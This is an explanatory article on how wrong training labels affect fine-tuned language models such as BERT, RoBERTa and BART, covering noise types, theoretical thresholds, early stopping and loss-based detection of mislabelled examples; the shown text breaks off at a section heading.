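# Label noise in fine-tuned language models: how accuracy falls, and which architectures and pre-training objectives hold up best

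## The models, the kinds of wrong label, and how the damage is measured

Label noise means wrong labels in a model's training data, even if the texts themselves are flawless. It matters in text classification, which sorts texts into fixed categories (news stories by topic, say, or film reviews into positive and negative), because a classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, and those labels usually include some mistakes. Annotators get tired or mix up similar categories, and some crowd workers click at random. Teams that cannot afford annotators write keyword rules to do the labelling, an approach called weak supervision, and the rules sometimes assign the wrong label.

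A common way to build a text classifier is to take a language model pre-trained on unlabelled text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the best-known starting point, and RoBERTa, BART, T5 and others followed. These models differ in architecture and in what they learned to predict before fine-tuning. The questions are how far accuracy falls as the noise rate (the share of training examples with a wrong label) rises, and whether the differences between the models affect that fall.

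### What one wrong label does

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, had language models read single steps from the how-to website wikiHow and predict which of 158 goals each step serves. One step in their noisy training data, "Rinse off the paste using warm water," is labeled "Coloring Hair" but belongs under "Making Skin Look Lighter". The mistake is easy to make because the step mentions neither skin nor hair, and hair dye is also a paste that people rinse off.

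The fine-tuning recipe in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) shows how this label affects training. BERT splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts one extra token in front, and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The extra token's vector represents the whole text. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, which multiplies that vector by a table of weights to get a score for each category. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For 158 categories, the new table holds about 121,000 weights, compared with BERT's 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and fine-tuning adjusts all of them together.

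Training tries to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

loss = −log P(recorded label | text).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that partway through training the model gives the true label, "Making Skin Look Lighter", a probability of 0.7 and a wrong label, "Coloring Hair", 0.2. If the recorded label is the true one, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it is the wrong one, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The formula has no term for whether the recorded label is true, so the wrong label makes the loss more than four times as large even though the model favors the correct answer.

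The wrong label also produces a larger correction. Cross-entropy pushes each category's score in proportion to the gap between the model's probability and the target, which is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other label. The true label would push the skin score up with a strength of 0.3, whereas the wrong label pushes the hair score up with a strength of 0.8 and the skin score down with a strength of 0.7. The more probability the model already gives the true category, the harder a wrong label pushes that category's score down.

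One such push has little effect when thousands of correct labels push the other way. But fine-tuning goes over the same examples several times, and a network with 110 million parameters can memorise individual wrong labels, fitting them even though no general pattern supports them.

### Seven pre-trained models

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned seven transformers that cover the main designs, and BART was the most accurate at most noise rates. Transformers are built from stacks of layers that compute each token's representation using other tokens. An encoder uses the tokens on both sides. A decoder uses only those to the left, which suits a model that writes one word after another. An encoder-decoder reads the text with one stack and writes with a second stack that uses the first stack's output.

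| Model | Layout | Parameters, base version | What it learned to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder, 12 layers | 110 million | Hidden words; whether a second passage follows the first |
| RoBERTa | Same as BERT | About 125 million | Hidden words |
| ALBERT | Encoder that reuses the same weights in every layer | 11 million | Hidden words; whether two neighbouring passages are in the right order |
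| XLNet | One 12-layer stack that learns from both sides of a word | Close to BERT | Words, in a shuffled order of prediction |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 124 million (small version) | The next word |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder, 12 + 12 layers | 220 million | Missing stretches of text; also the answers to some labelled tasks |
| BART | Encoder-decoder, 6 + 6 layers | About 120 million | The original text, from a damaged copy |

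T5 is about twice the size of most of the others because it has a full encoder and a full decoder, whereas BART splits the usual twelve layers between the two. ALBERT is the outlier, with only 11 million parameters according to *Local and Global Context-Based Pairwise Models for Sentence Ordering* (2021). It is this small mostly because its layers share weights. The paper that introduced it, *ALBERT* (2019), describes this sharing as a form of regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. The sharing might therefore help ALBERT resist wrong labels, but its small size could just as easily hurt, so this needs testing.

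An example makes the last column of the table easier to follow. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, uses the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week."

| Objective | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT) | Thank you (blank) (blank) me to your party apple week. | "for", "inviting" and "last", each on its own |
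| Permuted prediction (XLNet) | Thank you … me to your party … week, every word in its usual place | "last"; then "for", given "last"; then "inviting", given both |
| Left-to-right prediction (GPT-2) | Thank you for inviting | "me", then "to", and so on |
| Span corruption (T5) | Thank you (gap 1) to (gap 2) week. | Gap 1: for inviting me. Gap 2: your party last. |
| Infilling (BART) | Thank you (blank) to your (blank) party last week. | The whole original sentence |
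| Sentence shuffling (BART) | The cake was excellent. Thank you for inviting me to your party last week. | Both sentences in their original order |

Masking is the oldest of these objectives after left-to-right prediction. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random (the example hides more, to make the pattern visible). It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank and 10% with a random word such as "apple", and leaves 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every chosen position. Any visible word might be a random replacement, so the model cannot just copy it. BERT also learned to decide whether one passage followed another or came from a different document.

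*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and masking but dropped the second task, which turned out not to help. It chose new tokens to mask each time a text was repeated, and trained for longer on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. Its larger vocabulary accounts for the extra 15 million parameters. ALBERT kept a second task but changed it. The two passages are always adjacent in the source text, and the model must predict whether they are in the right order.

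In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) shuffled the order in which the model predicts words, but kept the words in their original positions. They criticized BERT for predicting each missing word separately. If "New" and "York" are both missing from "New York is a city", BERT predicts "York" without using "New", whereas XLNet predicts "New" first and then uses it to predict "York". They also objected that BERT trains on artificial blanks that never appear in real text. XLNet does hide words from the model, but it never puts an artificial symbol or a wrong word into the sentence.

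GPT-2 has the simplest objective of the seven. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version first.

T5 and BART are both pre-trained on text with whole stretches removed. T5 writes only the missing pieces, each tagged with the number of its gap, while BART writes out the whole text. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced each missing stretch with a single blank, whatever its length, and sometimes inserted a blank where nothing was missing (like the second blank in the table). BART therefore has to work out how much text is missing as well as what it was.

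BART and T5 also classify differently after fine-tuning. BART receives the same text in its encoder and decoder, and a new layer predicts the category from the decoder's final state, much as in BERT. T5 has no such layer and writes the category's name as text, so a wrong label trains it to write the wrong words. T5 was also trained on labelled data before fine-tuning, because its final pre-training mixed supervised tasks with gap-filling.

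Lewis and colleagues compared these objectives on correctly labelled data, using models of comparable size trained for the same number of steps on the same kinds of text. They scored each model on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BART reached about 84% accuracy with single-word masking, word deletion or infilling, 83.8% with infilling plus sentence shuffling, and 81.5% with shuffling alone. A plain left-to-right model reached 80.1%. The kind of gap-filling hardly mattered, but models trained with some gap-filling did better than those without it. The seven public models, by contrast, differ in layout, size, objective and amount of training text all at once, so a gap between RoBERTa and BERT under label noise could come from RoBERTa having ten times as much training text as easily as from its objective.

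Five of the seven objectives (those of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, T5 and BART) are forms of denoising pre-training, in which the model learns to restore deliberately corrupted text. The target is always the true original, and the model is penalized for failing to reproduce it. Label noise instead leaves the text intact and corrupts the target, so the model is penalized for giving the correct answer. Practice at guessing that "apple" should read "last" might help a model notice that "Coloring Hair" is a bad label for a step about skin, but the training objective doesn't ensure this.

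### Three ways for a label to be wrong

Experiments need wrong labels in known amounts, and the cheapest way to get them is to take a clean dataset and flip some labels at random. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, give the two standard recipes. Write k for the number of categories and ε for the noise rate. Under symmetric noise a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other categories:

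P(noisy label j | true label i) = 1 − ε if j = i, and ε / (k − 1) otherwise.

Under single-flip noise, all mislabeled examples from a given category get the same wrong label. Each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to that wrong label with probability ε. With only two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, the two kinds of noise are identical.

A noise transition matrix records either recipe in full. It has a row for each true label and a column for each recorded one, and the entry in row i, column j is the probability that an example of category i ends up with label j. Here is the matrix for four of the wikiHow categories, with single-flip noise at a rate of 30%:

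| True label | Recorded: Skin | Recorded: Hair | Recorded: Fruit | Recorded: Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making Skin Look Lighter | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coloring Hair | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing Fruit | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Growing Trees and Shrubs | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to one. Symmetric noise at the same rate would put 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else. In both matrices the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, a property called diagonal dominance, so the correct label is still the most common one for every category. The margin is smaller under single-flip noise, where the largest wrong entry is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

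The matrix also shows how a moderate noise rate can leave a small category with mostly wrong labels. Suppose the data contain 1,000 steps about skin and 200 about hair, and the noise rate is 30% throughout. Then 300 skin steps are labelled as hair, and only 140 hair steps keep their correct label. Of the 440 examples labelled "Coloring Hair", 68% are wrong. This is a practical worry because real datasets tend to have a few large categories and many small ones, as does the training set Wu and colleagues built.

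What the matrix cannot hold is the text. Both recipes flip labels without looking at it, so that

P(noisy label | true label, text) = P(noisy label | true label).

Wu and colleagues point out that real annotators make some random slips but are more likely to go wrong on hard cases. Someone labeling "Rinse off the paste using warm water" may well get it wrong, but would hardly ever mislabel a step that mentions skin. Keyword rules also make errors that depend on the text. Zhu and colleagues used labels from word lists for two sets of African-language news headlines. A rule for the topic "Africa" looked for the names of African countries and their capitals, so a headline that names a capital for some other reason always gets the wrong label. When the chance of an error depends on the text, the noise is instance-dependent, and the relevant probability is the one on the left of the equation above.

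A model can learn quite different things from two datasets that have the same noise rate and even the same transition matrix. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 skin steps are ambiguous and 750 are plain, and that annotators label 90% of the ambiguous steps and 10% of the plain ones "Coloring Hair". That makes 225 errors among the ambiguous steps and 75 among the plain ones, or 300 in total. The first row of the matrix is then 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, the same as for random single-flip noise at a 30% rate. But among the ambiguous steps, the wrong label is nine times as common as the right one.

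### Three measures of damage

Researchers usually measure the damage by accuracy on clean test data, the share of correct predictions on separate examples whose labels are right. This accuracy depends heavily on when training stops. A model fine-tuned on noisy labels typically improves at first, as it learns the general pattern, and then gets worse as it memorises the errors. Peak accuracy is clean-test accuracy at the best point of training, which researchers find using a validation set of held-back examples. Final accuracy is clean-test accuracy after the full training run. Early stopping means ending training once validation accuracy stops improving.

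Peak accuracy and accuracy at the end of training can differ widely. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on AG-News, a collection of news stories in four categories, and gave 40% of the training examples a wrong label at random. Peak accuracy was 92.4%, 2 points below the 94.4% reached with clean labels. When they let training run until the loss settled, accuracy ended at 84.5%, nearly 10 points below the 94.1% reached with clean labels. Wu and colleagues report peak accuracy, which they note works much like early stopping and keeps the model from overfitting the wrong labels. Such results are weak evidence of how accurate a model will be if it is trained for too long.

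In practice, the validation labels are probably as bad as the training labels. Wu and colleagues used a clean validation set, while Zhu and colleagues used a noisy one and checked how much this affected test accuracy. Below 60% symmetric noise or 40% single-flip noise, the choice often changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At higher rates, the difference reached about two points.

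Accuracy drop is the accuracy after training on clean labels minus the accuracy after training on noisy labels, in percentage points. It sounds like another way of putting the same information, but it can rank models in the opposite order. Consider two invented models:

| Noise rate | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B | Drop of A | Drop of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 84% | – | – |
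| 20% | 89% | 83% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 40% | 85% | 81% | 7 points | 3 points |
| 60% | 78% | 76% | 14 points | 8 points |

Model A is more accurate than model B at every noise rate in the table, but it also loses more accuracy to noise at each rate. B can fairly be called more robust because its accuracy drops less, while calling A more robust would be a loose way of saying that it is more accurate. A is the better choice for classifying a messy dataset, at least up to the highest noise rate in the table. But testing whether some feature of a model protects it from wrong labels requires comparing the drops, because A was already ahead before any noise was added.

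The drop also has a weakness. A model that ignored the text and always gave the same answer would be useless, yet its drop would be zero because it would score the same after clean and noisy training. A small drop is only useful if the model also scores well after clean training.

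## What theory predicts: when correct labels outvote wrong ones

In principle, random flips need not reduce a classifier's accuracy, even when they leave most of its training labels wrong, as long as the correct label is still the most common one among similar texts. Suppose a training set has 1,000 similar stories about sport and only 300 of them are labelled "sport". A model that learns the most common label still classifies such stories correctly if every other label appears on fewer than 300 of them.

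### Symmetric noise narrows the lead but keeps the order

Take a text x and let p_j be the probability that its true category is j. For most texts one category has a probability close to 1, but a story about a football club's debts might be 60% sport and 40% business. With k categories and symmetric noise at rate ε, the recorded label can end up as j in two ways. The true category may be j and the label may survive, which has probability p_j(1 − ε). Or the true category may be a different one and the flip may land on j, which has probability (1 − p_j) × ε/(k − 1). The sum of the two is

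P(noisy label j | x) = ε/(k − 1) + p_j × κ, where κ = 1 − εk/(k − 1).

The first term is the same for every category, and κ multiplies every clean probability alike. So while κ is positive, the categories keep their order and the true one stays on top. That holds as long as ε is below (k − 1)/k. At exactly that rate all labels are equally likely whatever the text, and above it the true category becomes the least common label. For a text whose true category is certain, the shares are:

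| Categories | Threshold | Correct label at 40% noise | Each rival | Correct label at 70% noise | Each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 13.3% | 30% | 23.3% |
| 158 | 99.4% | 60% | 0.25% | 30% | 0.45% |

With four categories and 70% noise, the correct label is still the most likely, though only narrowly. For the story about the football club, sport's lead shrinks from 20 points to 1.3 (27.3% against 26%).

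Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below the threshold a classifier trained on noisy labels can match the best possible classifier trained on clean ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose probability estimates converge on the true ones as the data grow, as those of some neural networks do. When they trained image classifiers with ten categories, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate neared 90%, the threshold for ten categories.

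*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved the same threshold earlier for loss functions whose values over all possible labels add up to the same total whatever the model predicts. Cross-entropy does not have this property. With two categories, its two possible losses add up to 1.39 if the model predicts 50/50 and to 2.41 if it predicts 90/10. The threshold still holds for cross-entropy when data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough, because the loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the noisy labels, and the correct category is still the most likely one.

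In a finite training set, the correct label can easily lose a narrow lead by chance. Among 15 sports stories with four categories and 70% noise, the correct label should appear 4.5 times on average and each wrong label 3.5 times, but the gap typically varies by nearly three labels in either direction. Among 1,000 stories, the averages are 300 and 233, and the gap typically varies by only about 23.

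Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a general bound. They measure how much of the clean lead survives in the noisy labels of each text, a quantity they call relative signal strength. Under symmetric noise it is κ for every text. Suppose training picks, from some family of classifiers, the one that best fits the noisy labels, and the family includes the ideal classifier for those labels. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error compared with the best possible classifier is at most

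u + (1/κ) × √(V/n).

Here n is the number of training examples, V measures how flexible the family is, and u is the share of texts whose signal strength falls short of κ. When symmetric noise is below the threshold, u is zero and only the second term remains. Keeping that term as small as in clean training takes 1/κ² times as many examples. With four categories, that factor is about 4.6 at 40% noise and 225 at 70%. With 158 categories, it is about 11 at 70% noise.

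By this measure, the 108,000 training stories of AG-News, with 70% of their labels randomly wrong, are worth about 480 correctly labeled ones. The bound describes only the worst case, but it helps explain why BERT lost about 10 points of accuracy at that noise rate in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, even though 70% is below the 75% threshold.

### When one rival gets all the wrong labels

Under single-flip noise, all of a category's wrong labels go to one other category. If the true category is certain, the wrong label becomes more common than the correct one when the noise rate ε passes 50%, regardless of the number of categories. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives a threshold of s/(s + 1) when each category's wrong labels spread evenly over s others, which is 50% for one other category and 83% for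 five.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, using several methods designed to cope with wrong labels. One of them, CleanLab, removes suspicious examples before training. When each category had a single rival, raising the noise from 40% to 60% cut accuracy with CleanLab from 83.4% to 21.7%. When the noise was spread over five rivals, the same increase cut accuracy only from 86.7% to 81.7%.

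A classifier can misclassify texts that could fit several categories at noise rates well below 50%. In the matrix from the previous section, 30% of skin and hair labels swap with each other, as do 30% of fruit and tree labels. Suppose the step "Pick a ripe lemon" belongs under skin with probability 40%, fruit 35% and trees 25%. Skin loses 12 points to hair and gains none back, so it ends with 28%. Fruit loses 10.5 points to trees but gains 7.5 from them, so it ends with 32%. The ideal classifier for the noisy labels therefore answers "Growing Fruit".

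Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues proved exactly when this can happen. If every text clearly belongs to one category, the correct label only needs to be the most common one for each text. If texts can be ambiguous, only errors spread evenly across categories are safe in every case, though the noise rate may vary from text to text.

Lopsided label errors can also reduce accuracy when there are only two categories. Priebe and colleagues cite a classical result that if flips hit one category at rate α and the other at rate β, both below 50%, the error of the best possible classifier can grow by a factor of up to 1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β)). With rates of 30% and 10%, the factor is 2, so a minimum error of 5% could become 10%, and more data would not fix it. If the best possible classifier makes no errors on clean labels, the bound stays at zero.

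### Errors that gather in one kind of text

The overall noise rate can be low even when wrong labels outnumber correct ones in part of the data. Suppose 5% of texts are of one confusing type, 60% of these carry the same wrong label, and all other labels are correct. The noise rate is then only 3%, but the ideal classifier for these labels gets every text of the confusing type wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 5 points. Training on more examples with the same noise makes this mistake more certain. With four categories and unlimited data, by contrast, symmetric noise at 70% does not lower accuracy.

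Such a loss is a lower bound for every method that uses only the noisy labels and makes no further assumptions. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues call this loss u in their bound, and they proved that in the worst case no training rule can avoid an error of (1 − 1/k) × u. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, found a similar lower bound for two categories, proportional to the noise level.

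In practice, the size of u depends on who makes the errors. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimated it for CIFAR-10N, which adds labels from human annotators to the CIFAR-10 photos. In its worst set of labels, 40.2% are wrong. They compared a classifier trained on these labels with one trained on the clean labels, and conjecture that the best guesses under the two sets differ on at most 4% of photos. If so, annotators seldom agreed on a wrong label often enough to outvote the correct one. That is encouraging, but CIFAR-10's ten kinds of everyday object are much easier to tell apart than 158 wikiHow goals.

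Accuracy also depends on where the mislabelled texts lie. In an experiment with artificial two-dimensional data in ten categories, Oyen and colleagues mislabelled the points farthest from any boundary between categories, and accuracy fell markedly at noise rates of 10% and 20%. Errors near a boundary can only shift it a little, but errors deep inside a category create a new boundary where none belongs. Human annotators mostly err on borderline cases, so the experiment probably overstates the harm they do. Keyword rules are more worrying because they also mislabel texts that clearly belong to one category, such as a headline about a football match in Cairo.

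### Why shared patterns come first

The argument so far assumes an ideal classifier that predicts the most common label. Whether a neural network does the same or memorises the wrong labels one by one depends on how training proceeds.

Each training step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest. The gradient, which determines that direction, is the sum of the individual examples' gradients. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, argues that this sum favors patterns that many examples share. If the network could fit each of two examples equally well using either a feature they share or a feature unique to that example, the shared feature counts twice in the sum and each unique feature counts once, so the network learns the shared feature faster.

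The effect grows quickly with the number of examples. Suppose m examples have gradients of equal length. The squared length of their sum is about m times that of a single gradient if the gradients are unrelated, and m² times if they all point the same way. The drop in loss from a small weight update is proportional to this squared length, so agreement among 100 examples speeds up learning by a factor of 100. Correctly labelled steps about lightening skin all push the network to connect similar words with the same goal, while random wrong labels push it in up to 157 other directions.

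Chatterjee tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training images. The network eventually fitted every label, right or wrong, but it learned the correct ones faster. At 25% and 50%, the correctly labelled images accounted for most of the drop in loss during the first few steps, and the images with shuffled labels accounted for most of it after that. At 75%, the images with shuffled labels accounted for most of the drop from the start because there were more of them, and the evidence that each correctly labelled image contributed more was weaker.

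A follow-up, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), argues that even without early stopping, the gradients of wrong labels are too weak to interfere with those of correct ones. This is only partly true of BERT. After full training on AG-News with 40% random label errors, it did far better than a model that had learned only the noise, but it still lost nearly 10 points. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects more fundamentally that the reasoning holds only at the very start of training, when the model still gets most examples wrong. Once it classifies the ordinary examples correctly, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the gradient.

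Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that even a linear model can first learn the true labels and later memorise the wrong ones. Their data form two clusters around opposite points, one for each category, and random noise flips some of the labels. The proof requires the clusters to be tight along the line that joins them. It also requires slightly fewer features than examples (between 80% and 100% as many if a fifth of the labels are wrong), and lets both numbers grow without limit. Early in training, the model's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, judged by their true labels, rises from about 50% to over 99.99%. If training continues forever, the model memorises every wrong label.

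The mechanism is the one in the previous section's example, where cross-entropy pushed harder the more the model disagreed with the recorded label. Take 1,000 examples, 200 of them mislabelled, and follow the total push along the line between the clusters:

| Probability the model gives the true category | Push from 800 correct labels | Push from 200 wrong labels | Net push towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
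| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 240 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

When the model's probability reaches 0.8, it matches the share of correct labels, and the shared direction can't reduce the loss any further. But each wrong label still pushes with a strength of 0.8, four times as hard as each correct one, so the model can now reduce the loss only by memorising, using features peculiar to single examples. These figures are simplified because they give every example the same probability, but they show why learning tends to come before memorising.

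### When early stopping should work

If a network learns the correct pattern before it fits the wrong labels, training can stop before it fits them. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that this works under fairly strict conditions. The inputs must form tight clusters, and all members of a cluster must have the same true category. The network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer, starts from random weights and minimises squared error. After a small number of steps, it gives the right category for every input near a cluster centre, including the training examples whose labels are wrong.

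The theorem allows errors that aren't random, but it limits the share of wrong labels in each cluster, so a low overall rate is not enough. This limit is much lower than the outvoting thresholds. Li and colleagues represent categories as numbers between −1 and 1, and the limit is an eighth of the gap between neighboring numbers. Priebe and colleagues calculate that this is at most 1/(4(k − 1)) for k categories, or 25% for two, 8.3% for four and 0.16% for 158. The limit falls as categories are added because more numbers have to fit in the same range, whereas the outvoting threshold rises. Li and colleagues hoped for a higher limit, and their experiments suggest that one exists. When they reassigned half of the MNIST labels at random and stopped training early, the network still gave nearly all training images their true label.

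Their second theorem explains why memorising takes longer. To give different answers to two nearly identical inputs, a network has to turn a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output. The distance its weights must move from their starting values is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between the inputs. Early stopping limits this movement. Penalising distance from the starting weights should have a similar effect, and so might fine-tuning methods that keep most of the weights fixed.

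*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the analysis to networks whose weights move far from their initial values. It studies a two-layer network that receives a label-dependent signal along with random clutter. In the first stage of training, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true category. If training stops there, test error is close to zero. If training continues until the training loss is close to zero, test error is at least half the lower of the two flip rates, so if both rates are 20%, test error is at least 10%. The test data in this second result reuse clutter from the training set, which makes memorisation more harmful than it would be on entirely new inputs.

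Nobody can calculate the right stopping point for a real network, so practitioners rely on validation accuracy. This can work even if the validation labels are noisy. Suppose a share a of the model's predictions is truly correct. Under symmetric noise, a correct prediction matches the recorded label with probability 1 − ε and a wrong one matches it with probability ε/(k − 1), so the measured accuracy is on average

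ε/(k − 1) + a × κ.

This is the outvoting formula with accuracy in place of p_j. Below the threshold, the model that scores best on noisy validation labels is also, on average, the best on clean ones. With 40% noise and four categories, BERT's accuracies of 92.4% at its peak and 84.5% at the end of training would appear as 56.5% and 52.8% on the noisy labels. The gap shrinks by more than half, but a validation set of several thousand examples is still large enough to detect it.

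### Pre-trained models and errors with a pattern

These analyses all cover training from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights, and the difference seems to matter. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT's accuracy stays level for a while before memorisation sets in, and that the same network without pre-training shows no such plateau.

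One possible reason is that pre-training already places texts of the same category close together. If so, the model can learn a correct rule quickly, and by the second theorem of Li and colleagues, it is slow to fit a wrong label in the middle of a tight cluster. Results from image classification fit this idea. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues kept a pre-trained image network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. On the CIFAR-10N labels that are 40.2% wrong, this reached 95.7% accuracy without any special treatment of noise. With random flips, accuracy also stayed nearly flat as the noise increased, while a full network trained from scratch on the same photos overfitted. The level of that accuracy depended on the pre-trained features, so a better pre-trained model would be more accurate at every noise rate, but its accuracy would drop just as much. The theory gives no particular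 reason to prefer denoising as the way to get good features.

The larger gap concerns errors that share a pattern. The proofs of Liu, Razavian and colleagues and of *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* assume random flips, and the theorem of Li and colleagues excludes any cluster in which wrong labels are common. In the previous section's example, 225 ambiguous steps about skin carried the label "Coloring Hair" and only 25 carried the right one. If the steps in each group have similar gradients, the combined gradient of the wrong group is nine times as long, and its squared length is 81 times as large. Chatterjee's argument suggests that the network would then learn the error early, as a general pattern, and that early stopping would preserve it. The model would also score higher for repeating the error on a validation set labelled in the same way.

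BERT behaves much as this argument predicts. When labels were flipped at random, Zhu and colleagues could tell most wrong labels from correct ones by their higher loss at the point of early stopping. Wrong labels produced by keyword rules were much harder to separate from correct ones, and BERT fitted both at similar rates.

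## Experiments with random label flips

Early stopping should handle random flips better than other label errors. Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, tested this on fine-tuned BERT. The studies are now dated, but their main result, that BERT learns the general pattern before it memorises wrong labels, has held up for random flips.

### Three phases of training

Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for named-entity tagging, in which a model labels each word of a sentence as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, or as not part of a name. They trained it on versions of CoNLL03, a standard set of news sentences, with up to 50% of the training labels randomly permuted. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the true names it finds).

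Training on noisy labels went through three phases:

- **Fitting.** BERT learns simple patterns that explain most of the data, and F1 rises quickly on both the training and the validation set.
- **Settling.** Both scores stay nearly flat. In the third and fourth epochs (passes through the training data), BERT learned no new examples at any noise rate.
- **Memorisation.** F1 on the noisy training set climbs again, while validation F1 falls.

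During settling, BERT matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would, because it kept predicting the true ones. Its accuracy on the wrong labels then rose in steps as it went over the same examples again, which is what one would expect of a model learning each label individually, with no pattern to help.

With 30% noise, validation performance during the settling plateau was only 0.9% lower than with unaltered labels. The plateau gets shorter as noise increases, but it lasts long enough that the exact stopping point matters little. A pre-trained image network had no such plateau and started memorising wrong labels on CIFAR-10 straight away.

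RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a 2020 successor to BERT and RoBERTa) went through the same phases as BERT. RoBERTa held up better than the other two, even though DeBERTa scores higher on public benchmarks. This is weak evidence for a ranking because the comparison uses training curves for only one dataset and one set of training settings.

Tagging words also differs from classifying sentences because a common name such as "Zurich" can appear in many training sentences, so the model may see correct labels for the same word alongside a wrong one. A news story or film review usually appears once, with one label. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) cites several studies estimating that 5% to 7% of the original CoNLL03 labels are wrong. The 0.9% loss is therefore the effect of adding random errors to a baseline dataset that already had some.

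The tendency to ignore isolated labels also makes rare categories harder to learn. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing a particular type of name, BERT needed about 25 examples before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. A model this slow to learn a rare category is vulnerable if some of that category's few labels are wrong.

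### Finding wrong labels by their loss

While BERT is settling, wrong labels stand out by their high loss. Tänzer and colleagues turned this into a detector that needs no clean data:

1. Fine-tune BERT for four epochs on the noisy data and record the loss of each training example.
2. Assume that the losses form two groups, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels. The sizes of the groups can be unknown.
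3. Choose the threshold that makes both groups as compact as possible, meaning that it gives the smallest total of squared distances between each loss and the average of its group.
4. Flag every example whose loss is at or above the threshold.

With hypothetical losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 3.8 and 4.2, a threshold between 0.3 and 3.8 gives groups with averages of 0.2 and 4.0. The squared distances from those averages add up to 0.1. Moving the threshold one place in either direction raises the total above 9, so the detector flags the examples with losses of 3.8 and 4.2.

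The table below shows the results on CoNLL03. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall, assuming the stated noise rates are exact.

| Noise rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct labels flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.2% | 95.9% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 1.1% |
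| 50% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 1.3% |

(The paper's own commentary gives an F1 of about 90–91%, which is lower than any figure in its table.)

The detector does better on noisier data because it wrongly flags about 1% of correct labels whatever the noise rate (last column), and these false alarms make up a smaller share of its flags when there are more wrong labels to find. On fairly clean data, the share is larger. If 2% of labels were wrong and the detector found 96% of them while flagging 1% of the correct ones, about a third of its flags would be mistakes.

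Losses also separate wrong labels from correct ones better when they are recorded early in training. Zhu and colleagues measured this separation using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When they recorded the losses at the point of early stopping, the AUC was above 0.9 even with 70% symmetric noise on AG-News. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) describes how the two groups of losses grow more alike as training continues. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested detection on finished models, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, a newer and larger decoder. Over nine text-classification settings, the best detection score had an average AUC of 0.72, and the others had 0.53 to 0.58.

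### Peak and final accuracy on news and film reviews

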